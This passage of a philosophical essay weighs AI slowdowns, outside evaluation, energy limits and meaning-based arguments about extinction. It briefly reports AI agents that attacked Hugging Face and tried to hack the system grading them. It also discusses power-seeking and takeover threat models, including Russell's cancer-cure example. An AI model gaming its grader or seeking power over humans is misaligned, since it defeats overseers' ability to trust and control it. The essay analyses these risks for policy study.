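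By November 2026 the proposal had led to some outside evaluation but no general agreement to slow down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have begun work with Anthropic, and that the White House accord with AI companies recommends similar steps. He welcomes the US government's moves to set up an incident hotline with China. He also outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking complete control of their own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

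Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection applies whatever one's reason for slowing down. Someone who wants human beings to keep control of their history has an additional reason to share it, because if a few executives set the pace for everyone, most people would already have lost their say in an important decision.

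### Slowing down and outside evaluation

Whether a slowdown is justified depends mainly on how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 5 per cent and a year's work would halve it, the reduction is 2.5 percentage points, which is above every threshold in the table on delay. If the risk is only 0.5 per cent, removing it completely would justify a year's delay if AI offered only ordinary medicine, but not if AI would prevent every death and make old people young.

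A slowdown could also make things worse. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes, or researchers might keep improving chips and algorithms, so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. Δ*p* would then be negative, and the pause would look even worse to someone who believes that extinction also destroys meaning. The dependence claim therefore raises the stakes but can't be used to work out which policy is safest.

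Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. Such a ban could itself be an existential catastrophe if the definition includes a drastic loss of potential. On Knutzen's and Masny's views, it would be less serious for the meaning of history, because people could still do science and art themselves, and more of that work would be left for them.

Outside evaluation is easier to recommend than a general slowdown because it causes much less delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether companies follow the practices they claim to follow. The evaluators would examine how companies train AI systems as well as the finished products.

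Bostrom supposes that a system with a risk *r* of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with probability *r*. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 50 per cent risk or a 1 per cent risk, and passes three independent tests. The chance that it is the safer kind rises from 50 to about 89 per cent. But if the two possible risks are 20 and 10 per cent, three passes raise that chance only to about 59 per cent. Such tests are better at finding terrible systems than at telling a dangerous system from a slightly less dangerous one, and they help only if companies act on the results.

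Nyholm's example of the Soviet warning system shows why engineers should want outside testers. If a tester had found the fault before September 1983, the engineers' work would not have depended on Petrov's judgement. A philosopher who rejects the dependence claim still has a reason to support testing, because it could prevent deaths, including their own.

### Energy limits, extinction and lasting harm

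Limits on the energy AI uses would do little to prevent extinction. Their main effect would be to modestly reduce the climate damage that later people inherit, because data centres use only a small share of the world's electricity. That reduction matters more to someone who worries about lasting harm than to someone who cares only about the chance that humanity survives.

Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish keeping something going in at least a minimal form from making it as good as possible. The United Nations' Brundtland Report of 1987 defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. A society that lived for ever at subsistence level would fit that definition, but it would lack the people Scheffler's historian and composer need, who have enough time and education to read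 books and go to concerts. It might be enough for Kauppinen, who thinks present work keeps much of its point if it makes later lives better, even when those lives remain poor.

Owe and Baum examined 82 publications on AI and sustainability and found that 74 gave no time scale for how long anything should last. A concern for meaning might suggest one, since on Kauppinen's view the next few centuries matter most to whether present work has a point. But climate damage would still harm people who live after that, so the reason to protect them has to be their welfare.

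A cap on AI's energy use would also be imprecise, because it would restrict controllers that save fuel along with video generators. A charge on emissions would target the harm more directly. As Bostrom notes, measures such as taxes on data centres slow AI down whatever their purpose. A government considering an energy limit should therefore also take into account the extra time it would give safety researchers and the cures it would delay.

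The philosophers disagree more sharply about whether to prevent extinction or lasting harm. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. One would lower the chance of extinction a century from now by 0.1 percentage points. The other would lower the chance that humanity falls into permanent poverty, also a century from now, by 0.3 points. Everyone now alive will probably be dead by then, so their interest in staying alive does not decide which programme to choose.

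On the standard account, the answer depends on how bad the poverty would be. Preventing it does more good than preventing extinction if it would destroy half the value of future lives (half of 0.3 is 0.15), but less if it would destroy only a fifth (a fifth of 0.3 is 0.06). Knutzen's reasons favour preventing extinction if people that poor could still do science. Johnston would prefer to prevent the poverty if it left people with nothing they could rightly value, since he finds such a future as demoralising as no future at all. Nyholm can most easily explain why causing the poverty would make a person's life anti-meaningful, because somebody would be there to suffer from it.

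Concern for meaning therefore justifies putting a larger share of effort into preventing lasting harm than a simple count of future people would, except where the main concern is Knutzen's unfinished projects. It also gives people a reason to prevent a comfortable future in which they have lost control, if the meaning of present lives depends partly on people being able to direct their own history.

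### If an AI catastrophe is very unlikely

Some people doubt that any of these measures is necessary, because they think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a leading argument for expecting one. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek power and permanently disempower humanity.

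Thorstad replies that an agent may find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek so much power that succeeding would be catastrophic for humanity. He concludes that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish this claim.

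One of Thorstad's examples comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which rejected it because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is evidence that AI can understand more than the literal meaning of instructions, but much weaker evidence about how an AI agent behaves when it works towards a goal for a long time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the system that graded their performance, but this fell far short of an attempt to rule humanity, so it does not refute Thorstad's argument.

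Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking argument does not rule out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing AI or gradually handing over their decisions to it. Still, the probability of catastrophe matters a great deal. No theory of meaning can make a catastrophe more likely, and if a policy does not reduce the risk, adding *μ* to the sum does not make the policy more valuable.

Doubts about the size of the extinction risk weaken a meaning-based case for reducing it more than they weaken a case that counts every future person. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million prevents 8,200 expected deaths among people now alive. If each person would also lose meaning worth half of her remaining life, the reduction is as good as preventing 12,300 deaths. That would justify a good deal of spending, but not a year's delay to cures that would save millions. If we count ten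 quadrillion future people, the same reduction would be worth ten billion lives. People who distrust arguments in which a tiny probability outweighs everything else may therefore find the meaning-based case more reasonable, but they also have to give it up sooner if the risk turns out to be tiny.

### Whether governments may act on a view of meaning

Even if Scheffler is right, it does not follow that a government may force companies to slow down on the basis of his view. Many of its citizens reject that view, and some think that God gives life its meaning. A government that restricts what people do should arguably give them reasons they could accept without agreeing on what makes life meaningful.

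In practice, a government can usually justify regulating dangerous AI by appealing to public safety, as it does when it regulates aircraft and medicines, because everybody has an interest in not dying. Public safety is a better public reason than the welfare of ten quadrillion possible people, since philosophers disagree about population ethics at least as much as they do about the meaning of life.

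The July statement shows that people can support the same measure for different reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the statement's wording let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather people had a plan in a crisis than panicked.

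A policy meant to protect meaning is harder to justify when it does not also make people safer. If AI systems kept everyone rich and healthy but people could never take back control, a government could not claim to be saving lives by preventing this. It could still appeal to self-government, which democracies already protect regardless of whether voting makes life meaningful. It would have a weaker case for banning AI from proving theorems so that mathematicians could have meaningful work. Spending public money is easier to justify than a ban, and governments already fund museums and orchestras although people disagree about their worth.

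Meijers and Wolters's argument from justice between contemporaries suggests that a government might protect humanity's future the way it protects education, without deciding which lives are worthwhile. But the argument still relies on the dependence claim, which Wolf and Timmerman have reasonable grounds to reject.

Individuals do not need the same kind of public justification. An engineer who thinks her work could be anti-meaningful may leave her job or demand better testing for that reason alone. Meaning-based reasons may therefore influence careers more than laws.

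### Whether hiding the danger would protect meaning

On the attitude reading, people lose their sense that life is worthwhile only if they believe the end is coming. This seems to imply that a government could protect meaning by hiding the danger. If AI systems were about to kill everyone and nobody could stop them, hiding this would spare people months or years of despair.

The attitude reading is a prediction about how people would react. It supports concealment only if we also assume that feeling one's life to be meaningful is what matters most. Scheffler's imaginary drug, which makes people falsely believe that humanity will survive, is a good test of that assumption. Someone who would refuse the drug thinks her confidence in humanity's survival should be well founded, so she has the same reason to object when a government lies to her about it.

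Concealment can also defeat its own purpose, because people who do not know about a danger cannot demand protection from it. Suppose that honest warnings about AI made everyone's life feel one per cent less valuable for ten years. Each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year. If people have 40 years left on average, the warnings would be worth this loss if they reduced the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The real loss may be smaller, since the Americans in Coleman and colleagues' surveys already thought extinction possible and did not seem to find healthcare or education pointless as a result.

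The hard case is a catastrophe that nobody can prevent. On the outcome reading, people should still know about it, because they can turn to projects they have time to finish. Someone who cares only about how meaningful life feels can't give that reply, and is left with the awkward result that people are better off not knowing if the knowledge would make them miserable. She could say that people have a right to the truth about their own deaths anyway, but then she has accepted that something besides felt meaning matters. A doctor who discovers that a patient has a month to live faces a similar choice, and few patients would want her to withhold the news because she thought they'd be happier without it.
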